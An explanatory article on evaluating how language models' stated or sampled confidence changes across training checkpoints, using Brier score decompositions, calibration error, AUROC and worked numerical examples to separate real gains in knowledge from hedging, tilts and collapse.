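# Telling real improvement from hedging and mode collapse when a language model's answers shift during training

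## What can change when a model's answers shift

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and two checkpoints often answer the same question differently. Suppose the question is whether a central bank will cut its interest rate in June, and the earlier checkpoint gives a probability of 90% while the later one gives 60%. Training may have taught the network something about inflation, or it may only have taught it to give smaller numbers whatever the question, and the shift would look the same in either case.

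The bank's decision in June will be only weak evidence about either checkpoint. A cut would mean the 90% forecast was closer to the truth, and a hold would mean the 60% forecast was, but a sound forecast of 60% misses four times in ten. Telling the two histories apart takes many resolved questions, meaning questions whose true answer or outcome can be looked up and used for scoring. Forecasting questions resolve as time passes, so they provide a steady supply of labels, though *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that resolved questions may already be in a model's pre-training data. Quiz questions and mathematics problems come with an answer key, but the grading is the weak point. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports a human audit that agreed with 195 of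 200 automatic grades; in the other five, the software had marked down a correct mathematical answer because of its formatting.

### Where in training the shift can arise

Pre-training adjusts the network's weights to assign higher probability to each next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. This objective is the logarithmic score, a scoring rule for probabilities, so there is some reason to expect the network's token probabilities to match real frequencies at this stage.

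Preference tuning comes later and trains on judgments of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgments, then train the language model to earn a high reward from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and takes gradient steps directly on the preference data (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

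Correctness-reward RL suits tasks where a program can check the result. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced it under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model earns a fixed reward if its answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on confidence, so a wrong answer given at 55% confidence earns the same zero as one given at 99%. A later section covers the evidence that training after pre-training worsens the match between a model's probabilities and how often its answers are correct.

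### What the number measures

"The model's confidence" can mean several things. Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes in words or digits, usually because the prompt asks for one. Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the text of an answer. Anyone with access to the output distribution can compute it, even if the model doesn't write a number. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities so that long answers don't score low merely because of their length. Sampling agreement is the share of answers that agree when the model is asked the same question repeatedly, and measuring it requires only those repeated samples. If seven of ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.7.

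*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts earlier work into the same families, but some methods combine them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, computes a confidence score by averaging over the ten digits that could begin a stated confidence, weighted by the model's probability for each. If a leading 9 and a leading 6 are equally likely, the score is 0.80.

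These readings are poor substitutes for one another. Across five open models and four question sets, Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The mean token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The models were not trained between the two measurements, so a team that rewrites its prompt between checkpoints can cause a large shift by accident. Stated confidence also depends on how the model is asked for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing under a penalty for errors. Rank correlations between the formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would mean the same ordering. The team had decided in advance that the formats needed a correlation of at least 0.60 to count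 as the same measurement. The largest of these models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger models may be more consistent.

It also matters whether the probability refers to an event in the world or to the correctness of the model's own answer. In the central bank example, it refers to an event whose outcome is the same for every checkpoint. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia and its confidence, the probability refers to whether its answer is correct. The base rate (the overall share of questions that resolve yes, or of answers that are correct) is then the model's accuracy, which changes with training. If one checkpoint answers "Sydney" at 60% and a later one answers "Canberra" at 90%, the outcome changes from incorrect to correct although the question is the same. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) caution in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction,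 and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Training can break that condition for confidence in a model's own answers, even when the questions stay the same.

### Scoring probabilities against outcomes

Let y be 1 if the event happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not, and let p be the probability that the model gave. Over N resolved questions the base rate is

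ȳ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ

so that if 60 of 100 questions resolve yes, it is 0.6. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and lower scores are better. The total score combines several qualities of a forecaster, which the next section separates.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast based on the outcome. It is proper if a forecaster whose best estimate is q minimizes the expected penalty by reporting q, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Gneiting and Raftery trace the word "proper"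 to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

Two lines of algebra show why the Brier score qualifies. If the event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, then

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not contain p, and the squared term is zero only when p = q, so the average penalty is lowest for an honest report. With q = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for an honest report and 0.33 for a report of 0.9. Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, the average would be 0.48 for an honest report of 0.6 but only 0.40 for a report of 1.0, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

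The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards honest forecasts. For a forecaster with no information about individual cases, the honest forecast is always the base rate. An overconfident model can therefore improve its score substantially by forecasting the base rate, without getting any better at telling cases apart.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is more forgiving still. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies; in the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 80 of 100 predictions made at 0.8 should be correct. To compute ECE, sort the forecasts into M bins of similar confidence, take the gap in each bin between the mean confidence and the observed frequency, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the questions:

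ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |frequencyₘ − confidenceₘ|

If a forecaster gives 100 events a probability of 0.9 and 60 of them happen, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30. A forecaster who gives the base rate for every question has an ECE of zero, the best possible score, so ECE alone is not enough to show that a model has learned.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the level of the probabilities and looks only at their order. Pick one case that resolved yes and one that resolved no:

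AUROC = P(p_yes > p_no) + ½ · P(p_yes = p_no)

If the yes cases got scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and the no cases got 0.7 and 0.2, the yes case scores higher in three of the four yes-no pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 means no discrimination. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the AUROC if their order stays the same.

Suppose the June question is one of 100. The earlier checkpoint gave 90% on every question, and 60 of the 100 resolved yes. Two later checkpoints both give 60% on the June question and average 60% across all 100. All figures are invented for illustration.

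| | Earlier checkpoint | Later, one number for everything | Later, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities written | 0.9 on all 100 | 0.6 on all 100 | 0.9 on 40, 0.6 on 20, 0.3 on 40 |
| Questions resolving yes | 60 | 60 | 36, 12 and 12 |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Both later checkpoints are perfectly calibrated and have better Brier scores than the earlier one. Only the checkpoint with three groups assigns higher probabilities to likely events than to unlikely ones.

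### Candidate explanations

Developers hope that a shift means the model's answers have become more informative. If so, the later checkpoint separates cases that the earlier one treated alike, as in the last column of the table, and some probabilities fall while others hold or rise.

A model may rescale its reported probabilities, for example by writing 0.6 wherever it used to write 0.9 and 0.5 wherever it used to write 0.7. This may make it better or worse calibrated, but it still ranks the cases in the same order.

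Hedging moves probabilities toward the base rate or the middle of the scale without distinguishing cases any better, and it can account for much of a measured gain. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its own success while it worked through ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, against a success rate of 0.057, and the paper attributes much of the fall in expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score to the agent learning the base rate. In the early steps of each task, where the base rate was 0.201, the Brier score dropped from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157. Always predicting 0.201 would have scored about 0.161, so learning the base rate could account for most of that drop. The untrained agent's confidence already distinguished successes from failures better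 than its Brier score suggested, since the quarter of tasks on which it was most confident succeeded at a rate of 0.557.

The survey of forecasting agents says that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage base-rate policies in some training set-ups. We would expect this from the algebra above.

Confidence collapse is the extreme case, in which stated confidence shrinks to one or a few values whatever the question. These values need not be near the base rate. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, 13,121 of 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or higher, yet when the same models could skip those questions to avoid a penalty, they skipped 26.8% of them. The audit compared finished models and did not follow any of them through training, so it documents the collapse but does not establish what caused it.

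In mode collapse, the model's samples concentrate on one answer or a few. If six of ten samples for the capital of Australia used to be "Canberra" and all ten are now "Sydney", sampling agreement has risen from 0.6 to 1.0 and the model has got worse. Agreement would have risen just as much if all ten were now "Canberra", so agreement alone cannot distinguish a model that has learned the answer from one whose samples have only become less varied.

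Last, a directional tilt moves probabilities toward one side of the scale, for instance toward "no". *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared a base model with versions trained on resolved questions under different scoring rules. On 965 held-out questions, the trained versions placed substantially more of their forecasts at low probabilities. When most events do not happen and a model's probabilities start too high, leaning toward "no" improves the Brier score even without information about which events will happen. However, the version trained on the Brier score also had the best AUROC in the comparison. A uniform downward shift cannot change AUROC, so training probably did more than tilt that version's forecasts.

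Several of these changes can happen in one training run. A model may learn something real about elections, lean toward "no" on every question, and round its probabilities to the nearest ten percent. The average shift will combine all three effects.

### Where "response style" comes from

Psychologists studied a version of this problem in questionnaires long before language models existed. In 1946, Lee Cronbach described "response sets", habits or temporary dispositions that lead a person to answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. *Content and Style in Personality Assessment* (Jackson and Messick, 1957) separated the content of an answer from the style of answering. According to Messick's encyclopedia article *Response Sets*, the two proposed the name "response style" in 1958 for lasting response sets that might reveal something about personality. Survey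 researchers now use the term more broadly. *Response Styles in Survey Research* (Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas) defines it as a tendency to respond in certain ways regardless of content and lists eight types, including agreeing with everything, choosing the midpoint and choosing the extremes.

The parallels with a language model are close enough to make the term useful. Hedging resembles midpoint responding, a directional tilt toward "yes" resembles habitual agreement, and the run of replies at 90 or above resembles extreme responding. The comparison requires only a regularity in how the model uses the scale that does not depend on the question's content, and does not require the model to have a personality.

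Such habits can produce spurious findings. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a study in which health consciousness and ethnocentrism correlated at 0.28, with no obvious theory to explain the link. When the researchers controlled for response styles, the correlation fell to 0.02. Attitude surveys have no answer key, so researchers have to correct for a response style by modelling it. Achievement tests do have a key, and Messick describes how habitual agreement affects scores on them, mostly those of people who are unsure. It narrows the gap between strong and weak students on items whose correct answer is "true", because weak students get these right by agreeing, and widens the gap on items whose correct answer is "false". A language model that leans toward "yes" would likewise look well informed on questions that resolve yes and do worse on the others.

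## Calibration and resolution: the parts of a Brier score

With an answer key, a score can be split into a part that depends on how a model uses the scale and a part that depends on how well it sorts the questions. The standard way to do this comes from weather forecasting. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The reliability term is the calibration error, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the corresponding outcome frequencies. The name is unfortunate because a high value is bad. Webster remarks in *Decomposing the Brier score as simple expectations* that "miscalibration" would have been a better word. Resolution measures how much outcome frequencies differ between groups of questions given different probabilities, and a high value is good. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes and doesn't depend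 on the forecasts.

Take 1,000 resolved questions, 300 of which resolved yes (the figures are invented). Checkpoint A gives 0.9 on 400 questions, and 200 of those resolve yes. It gives 0.1 on the other 600, and 100 of those resolve yes. Training then continues from A, and B, C and D are three checkpoints it might lead to:

- B sorts the questions exactly as A does, but gives 0.5 where A gave 0.9 and 0.167 where A gave 0.1.
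- C gives 0.3 to everything.
- D gives 0.9 on 400 questions and 0.1 on 600, as A does, but 225 of its high forecasts and only 75 of its low ones resolve yes.

### Deriving the identity

As before, p is the forecast and y is the outcome. We write c for the fraction of questions with forecast p whose outcome was yes, which is the conditional expectation of y given p. For checkpoint A, c is 0.5 where p is 0.9 and 0.167 where p is 0.1.

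Split the forecast error in two, p − y = (p − c) + (c − y), then square it and average over all questions:

E[(p − y)²] = E[(p − c)²] + E[(c − y)²] + 2E[(p − c)(c − y)]

The last term is zero. Among questions that share a forecast, p − c is constant, and c − y averages to zero because c is the mean of y in that group. So the Brier score is the calibration error plus E[(c − y)²], the variance of outcomes within the groups.

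The law of total variance deals with the remainder. The total variance of the outcomes equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance of the group means, so E[(c − y)²] = Var(y) − Var(c). Substituting gives

E[(p − y)²] = E[(p − c)²] − Var(c) + Var(y)

which is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, credits the split into two terms to Sanders in 1963 and the version with three to Murphy. Murphy's own route was much longer. According to Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, it involved geometrical arguments and solving one quadratic equation after another.

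To compute the terms from data, group the questions by forecast. Suppose the model used K different values, gave the value Pₖ to nₖ questions, and oₖ of those resolved yes. Then

reliability = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · (Pₖ − oₖ/nₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · (oₖ/nₖ − ȳ)²

uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ)

For checkpoint A, reliability is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.167)² = 0.0667. Resolution is 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.167 − 0.3)² = 0.0267. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the Brier score is 0.250.

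| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.9 on 400, 0.1 on 600 | 0.5 on 400, 0.167 on 600 | 0.3 on 1,000 | 0.9 on 400, 0.1 on 600 |
| Resolving yes | 200 and 100 | 200 and 100 | 300 | 225 and 75 |
| Mean forecast | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.0667 | 0 | 0 | 0.0459 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.0267 | 0.0267 | 0 | 0.0459 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
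| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.183 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

### Reading the four checkpoints

B has the best Brier score of the four, but its answers contain no information about individual questions that A's didn't already have. The whole gain of 0.067 comes from the reliability term, which reflects a change in how the model uses the probability scale. That gain is still useful to anyone who acts on the probabilities.

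C and D have the same Brier score, 0.210, but C has lost A's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, while D separates them better than A did. A team that tracked only the Brier score would rate the two training runs equally, and a team that tracked only ECE would prefer C. Resolution distinguishes them (0 for C, 0.0459 for D), as does AUROC (0.50 for C, 0.75 for D).

D also shows that forecasts can improve without any change in their distribution. Like A, it has 400 forecasts at 0.9 and 600 at 0.1, so its mean is also the same. At least 50 forecasts must have changed, since a net 25 questions that resolved yes moved up to 0.9 and a net 25 that resolved no moved down to 0.1, but these moves cancel in any summary that leaves out the outcomes. B and C show the same drop in mean forecast, from 0.42 to 0.30, although only one of them lost information.

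Better sorting can improve the reliability term as well as the resolution term, so the two terms do not fully separate changes of scale from changes of knowledge. D uses the scale just as A does, but its reliability term fell from 0.0667 to 0.0459 because the forecasts stayed at 0.9 and 0.1 while the frequencies moved toward them. About half of D's gain of 0.040 therefore appears under calibration, even though better sorting produced all of it. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes more generally that changing a forecasting scheme usually changes both terms.

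### The terms as differences between scores

Siegert's proof expresses reliability and resolution as differences between the scores of three sets of forecasts: the forecasts as issued, a recalibrated set that replaces each forecast with the observed frequency for that forecast, and a constant forecast at the base rate. Reliability is the score of the issued forecasts minus the score of the recalibrated ones, and resolution is the score of the constant forecast minus the score of the recalibrated ones. Three of the four checkpoints fit this scheme. If A is the issued forecast, B is its recalibrated version and C is the constant, so reliability is 0.250 − 0.183 and resolution is 0.210 − 0.183, as before.

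Resolution is therefore how much a model's sorting of questions would improve the Brier score over always forecasting the base rate, once the model's probabilities had been recalibrated. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can always, in principle, fix reliability but can't improve resolution. It can reduce resolution if it maps two different forecasts to the same number, because that merges their groups. C could arise from B in this way.

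Forecasts should sometimes be compared with something other than the base rate. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009, using a score for continuous quantities that is related to the Brier score. Temperatures rose over those years, so a forecast based on the previous summer did better than the long-run distribution. The resolution was 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run distribution, but 0.043 against the forecast based on the previous summer.

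A similar problem can arise with a mixed set of questions for a language model. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 questions concern politics and 50 of those resolve yes, while the other 500 concern sport and 250 resolve yes. A model that can only distinguish the two topics can give 0.1 to every politics question and 0.5 to every sport question, and its resolution will be 0.04, which is higher than A's. Computing the terms separately for each topic gives a resolution of zero in both.

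The uncertainty term can change a Brier score even when the quality of the forecasts stays the same. Webster compares a forecast that a fair coin will land heads with a forecast that two fair coins will both land heads. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated and know everything there is to know, but their expected Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.1875 because the outcomes differ in variance. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which applies Murphy's decomposition to language models' forecasts on prediction markets, avoids such mismatches by comparing two models only on markets where both made a forecast. When a model forecasts whether its own answers are correct, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 90% cuts uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.09, so the Brier score can fall by 0.16 with no change in reliability or resolution.

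### A constant forecast can have zero calibration error

Suppose a model gives the same probability r to every question. All N forecasts fall in one bin, wherever the evaluator puts the bin edges. The mean confidence in that bin is r and the observed frequency is the base rate ȳ, so

ECE = |r − ȳ|

which is zero when r = ȳ. Resolution is zero for every r, because there is only one group and its frequency is the base rate. The Brier score is then (r − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

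Checkpoint C is the case r = 0.3. A constant 0.5 on the same questions would have the same ECE (0.20) and Brier score (0.250) as checkpoint A, even though only A sorts the questions. A collapsed model is perfectly calibrated if the one probability it gives equals the base rate.

A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day is well-calibrated, but DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call such a forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows that frequency. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, point out that a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small, so a low score doesn't demonstrate expertise. They recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score and by how well they sort events.

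How much a constant forecast loses depends on what there was to know. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an example with two equally common types of case. The event happens 90% of the time in one type and 10% in the other, and a model gives 0.5 to both. It is perfectly calibrated, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. Someone who used the type would score 0.09. The missing 0.16 is a "grouping" loss, the information that disappears when a model compresses everything it can see into one number:

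E[(p − y)²] = E[(p − c)²] + E[(c − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

Here q is the true probability given all the available data, and the middle term is the grouping loss. A calibration curve cannot show the grouping loss, because calibration depends only on p and y.

Webster's derivation looks almost the same as Murphy's, but it conditions on the data instead of the forecast, which changes what the terms mean. If the available data are enough to sort the questions as A does, Webster's version gives C a resolution of 0.0267 and a calibration error of 0.0267, while Murphy's gives zero for both. In Webster's version, resolution measures how informative the data are, and the calibration term includes every failure to use them. Conditioning on the forecast is better for comparing checkpoints, because the aim is to measure how well the model's own forecasts separate the questions.

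The grouping loss can be large in language models. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 factual questions from the EntityQuestions set with the open model Qwen3-14B. About 27% of the answers were correct. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.529 and a Brier score of 0.455, worse than the roughly 0.20 it would have scored by always stating the base rate. Yet its AUROC was 0.812, so, like checkpoint A, its confidence was useful for ranking answers but poorly calibrated.

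Xi and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations just before the answer, on a different question set. On EntityQuestions the probe had an AUROC of 0.913 and a Brier score of 0.097, so the network held information about its own correctness that was missing from the numbers it stated. Murphy's resolution term applies only to those stated numbers. Resolution can therefore be low even when the network has the information, and a rise could mean that training taught the model to report what it already encoded.

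### Refinement, and what it means to know more

DeGroot and Fienberg keep the two-term version of the identity:

Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[c(1 − c)]

The second part is refinement, which equals uncertainty minus resolution. It is the Brier score the forecasts would have after perfect recalibration, so lower is better under this sign convention. Refinement is 0.183 for A and B, 0.210 for C and 0.164 for D. On a fixed set of questions, it gives the same information as resolution.

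Their report also defines "knows more" without relying on any score. One forecaster is *sufficient* for another if someone who sees only the first forecaster's numbers could imitate the second by adding random noise. The imitation has to reproduce the overall relationship between the second forecaster's numbers and the outcomes, but not each individual forecast.

D is sufficient for A in this sense. Suppose we change a random one in seven of D's 400 high forecasts (about 57) to 0.1, and about 57 randomly chosen low ones to 0.9. There are still 400 high forecasts, and on average 200 of them resolve yes, which is A's record. D's forecasts with some noise added are therefore as good as A's, but no amount of noise would turn A's forecasts into D's.

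Sufficiency gives only a partial ordering. Two models may each have information that the other lacks, say one about elections and the other about football, and then neither can imitate the other. Among calibrated forecasters, the one who always gives the base rate ranks lowest, and the one who gives only 0 or 1 and is always right ranks highest.

### Other scoring rules

Nothing in this depends on squared errors. DeGroot and Fienberg proved a calibration–refinement split for every strictly proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events, and Bröcker gave the three-term form for events with any finite number of outcomes. Two functions replace the squares. The entropy e(q) is the expected penalty for reporting q when q is the true probability, and the divergence d(p, q) is the extra penalty for reporting p when the truth is q. Then

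expected score = e(ȳ) − E[d(ȳ, c)] + E[d(p, c)]

The terms are again uncertainty, resolution and reliability, in that order. For the Brier score, e(q) is q(1 − q) and d(p, q) is (p − q)², which recovers Murphy's identity. For the logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The entropy e(q) is then Shannon's entropy, and the divergence d(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions.

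The choice of rule can change the ranking. With natural logarithms, the four checkpoints score as follows (lower is better):

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.217 | 0 | 0 | 0.154 |
| Resolution | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.765 | 0.548 | 0.611 | 0.655 |

C and D tied on the Brier score, but C does better on the logarithmic score. D gave a probability of only 0.1 to what happened on 250 questions, and the logarithmic penalty for each of those is 2.3. Bröcker warns that a proper score may rank two imperfectly calibrated forecasters in either order, even if one is sufficient for the other, because poor reliability can outweigh better resolution.

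If one forecaster is sufficient for another, its resolution is at least as high under every strictly proper rule, so D beats both A and C on resolution whichever rule the evaluator picks. If neither is sufficient for the other, the ranking can depend on the rule. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts. The one that does at least as well on the Brier score does worse on the spherical score, another proper rule. Calibration is more robust, since they prove that a calibration error that shrinks to zero under the squared rule also does so under every bounded proper rule. A claim that one checkpoint has higher resolution than another is therefore safer if it holds under more than one scoring rule.

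### When unequal forecasts share a bin

Murphy's identity is exact if every group contains a single forecast value. This is often easy to arrange for stated confidence, because models tend to write round numbers, and for sampling agreement, which can take only a few values when there are ten samples. Token probabilities are nearly all different, so evaluators put them into bins and use the average forecast in each bin. The three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (2008), worked out what is missing:

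Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − 2 × within-bin covariance

The variance measures how much the forecasts within each bin differ from one another. The covariance measures whether events happen more often when the forecasts within a bin are higher.

Coarse bins can hide a difference between checkpoints. In the extreme case, all of A's forecasts go into one bin. The mean forecast is 0.42 and the frequency is 0.30, so reliability is 0.0144, resolution is zero, and the three terms add up to 0.2244 instead of 0.250. With one bin, D's three terms are identical to A's, and the entire difference between the checkpoints is now in the covariance, which is 0.064 for A and 0.084 for D.

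Stephenson and colleagues measured the effect of binning on 4,928 forecasts of whether sea surface temperatures along the equatorial Pacific would be above normal. The true Brier score was 0.19. With few bins, the three usual terms together overstated it by up to 25%, and the within-bin terms were substantial with five bins or fewer.

There is no agreed way to assign the leftover to resolution or reliability. Stephenson and colleagues add it to resolution because a one-to-one recalibration cannot easily remove it, while Siegert's score differences include it in reliability. For A in a single bin, Stephenson and colleagues' method gives a resolution of −0.026 and a reliability of 0.014, and Siegert's gives zero and 0.040. Two teams could therefore correctly report different resolution and reliability values for the same model.

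With one bin, the five-term identity is the same as a decomposition that J. F. Yates published in 1982, which has the advantage of needing no bins:

Brier score = Var(p) + Var(y) − 2Cov(p, y) + (mean of p − ȳ)²

The squared difference of means measures an overall bias toward yes or no, and the covariance shows how well the forecasts separate the yes cases from the no cases. Var(p), the variance of the forecasts, is harder to interpret. Yates advised forecasters to keep it small, but noted that it reaches zero only when every forecast is the same, which makes the covariance zero too. Hebling Vieira rearranges the formula so that one term penalizes any mismatch between the spread of the forecasts and the spread of the outcomes. This makes it easy to see what a perfect forecast requires, but the term is a poor guide to how good other forecasts are. It rises from 0.004 at checkpoint A to 0.087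 at checkpoint B, although B is better calibrated and has a lower total score.

### Letting the data choose the bins

Results can depend heavily on where the bins are. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots how often it rained against the forecast probability for 86 days in Niamey, Niger, and the curves are very different with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The paper instead uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting recalibrated probabilities that never decrease as the original forecast increases.

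The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the solution. It sorts the forecasts and computes the frequency for each distinct value. Wherever a forecast has a lower frequency than the next lower forecast, it merges the two groups and gives both the pooled frequency. It repeats this until no such pair is left. If equal numbers of questions received 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the frequencies were 0.10, 0.35 and 0.25, the algorithm would merge the upper two groups at 0.30 and stop. The final groups serve as the bins, so no one has to choose the bins by hand.

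Each term is then a difference between two scores, as in Siegert's decomposition. Miscalibration is the original score minus the score after isotonic recalibration. Discrimination is the score of the base rate minus the score after isotonic recalibration. The terms always add up exactly and are never negative, and the method works for any proper score. If the observed frequencies already rise with the forecasts, as they do for all four checkpoints, the Brier score's miscalibration and discrimination equal Murphy's reliability and resolution.

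For the rain forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues report these figures:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Same ensemble, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Climatology-based reference | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

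The raw ensemble, from a world-leading forecasting system, had a worse Brier score (0.266) than a constant forecast at the base rate would have had (0.244). The corrected version scored much better, entirely because of better calibration. Its discrimination was lower, though with only 86 days that drop may be noise. A clearly better Brier score with no gain in discrimination is the pattern to look for when comparing two checkpoints of a language model.

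Murphy's resolution ignores direction, which the isotonic version also corrects. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that is always certain and always wrong. Its resolution is as high as possible, because its forecasts separate the yes cases from the no cases perfectly, and its reliability term is 1. A milder case is a checkpoint that swaps A's labels, giving 0.1 to the 400 questions and 0.9 to the 600. Murphy's resolution stays at 0.0267, while the Brier score rises to 0.570 and AUROC falls to 0.31. Isotonic regression cannot reverse the order, so it merges the two groups at 0.3, which makes discrimination zero. Whether zero is the fairer figure depends on the purpose, because a reversed forecaster does hold information, but nobody could use it without first finding out that the forecaster is reversed.

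Isotonic regression is better known as a way to correct forecasts, but that use needs different data from the decomposition. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) explains that the decomposition is a diagnosis, so the fit uses the same cases that it evaluates, whereas a recalibration map meant for future forecasts must be tested on independent cases. Because the diagnostic fit is evaluated on the outcomes used to produce it, it somewhat overestimates how well the model could score after recalibration. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that Murphy's terms have the same bias when computed from a sample.

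## Hedging: a change of scale or a change of information

Suppose a later checkpoint works out nothing new about a question and only rewrites the number that the earlier checkpoint would have given. If the rewriting pulls every number toward some central value m, the change is a pure hedge. The simplest form is

p′ = m + λ(p − m), with 0 ≤ λ < 1

where p is the old probability, p′ is the new one, and m is the base rate or 0.5. With m = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, a forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.6. At λ = 0 every answer is m, which is confidence collapse.

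A hedge does not have to be linear. Checkpoint B from the previous section is a hedge of checkpoint A because it turns 0.9 into 0.5 and 0.1 into 0.167, both toward the base rate of 0.3. The essential property is that p′ depends on the question only through p, so a hedge cannot separate two questions to which the old checkpoint gave the same score.

### Justified caution

A hedge can still be an improvement. If we apply the linear formula to checkpoint A with m = 0.3, the Brier score is

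0.21 − 0.128λ + 0.168λ²

A's score is 0.250 at λ = 1 (no hedging), falls to 0.186 at λ = 0.38, and climbs back to 0.210 at λ = 0. A was so overconfident that any amount of hedging toward the base rate improves its score, including total collapse. B was already calibrated, so hedging only hurts it. Halving the distance to the base rate worsens its score from 0.183 to 0.190. Hedging is justified up to the point where the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, but it improves only calibration and adds no knowledge about individual questions.

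*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple classifier whose confidence and expertise can vary independently. The data are two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of equal size, and the classifier converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The length of the weight vector sets how extreme the probabilities are (the "confidence level"), and its direction sets how well they separate the clouds (the "expertise level"). The classifier is calibrated when the two levels are equal. Shortening the vector hedges the probabilities toward 0.5 without changing the expertise level.

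Whether a language model needs more caution or less depends on the task. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that models forecasting real events hedge too much toward 0.5, often giving about 0.6 when 0.85 would be right. They suspect RLHF is the cause, but their experiments only tested ways to correct the hedging. Multiplying the log-odds of each forecast by √3, which turns 0.6 into 0.67, improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark.

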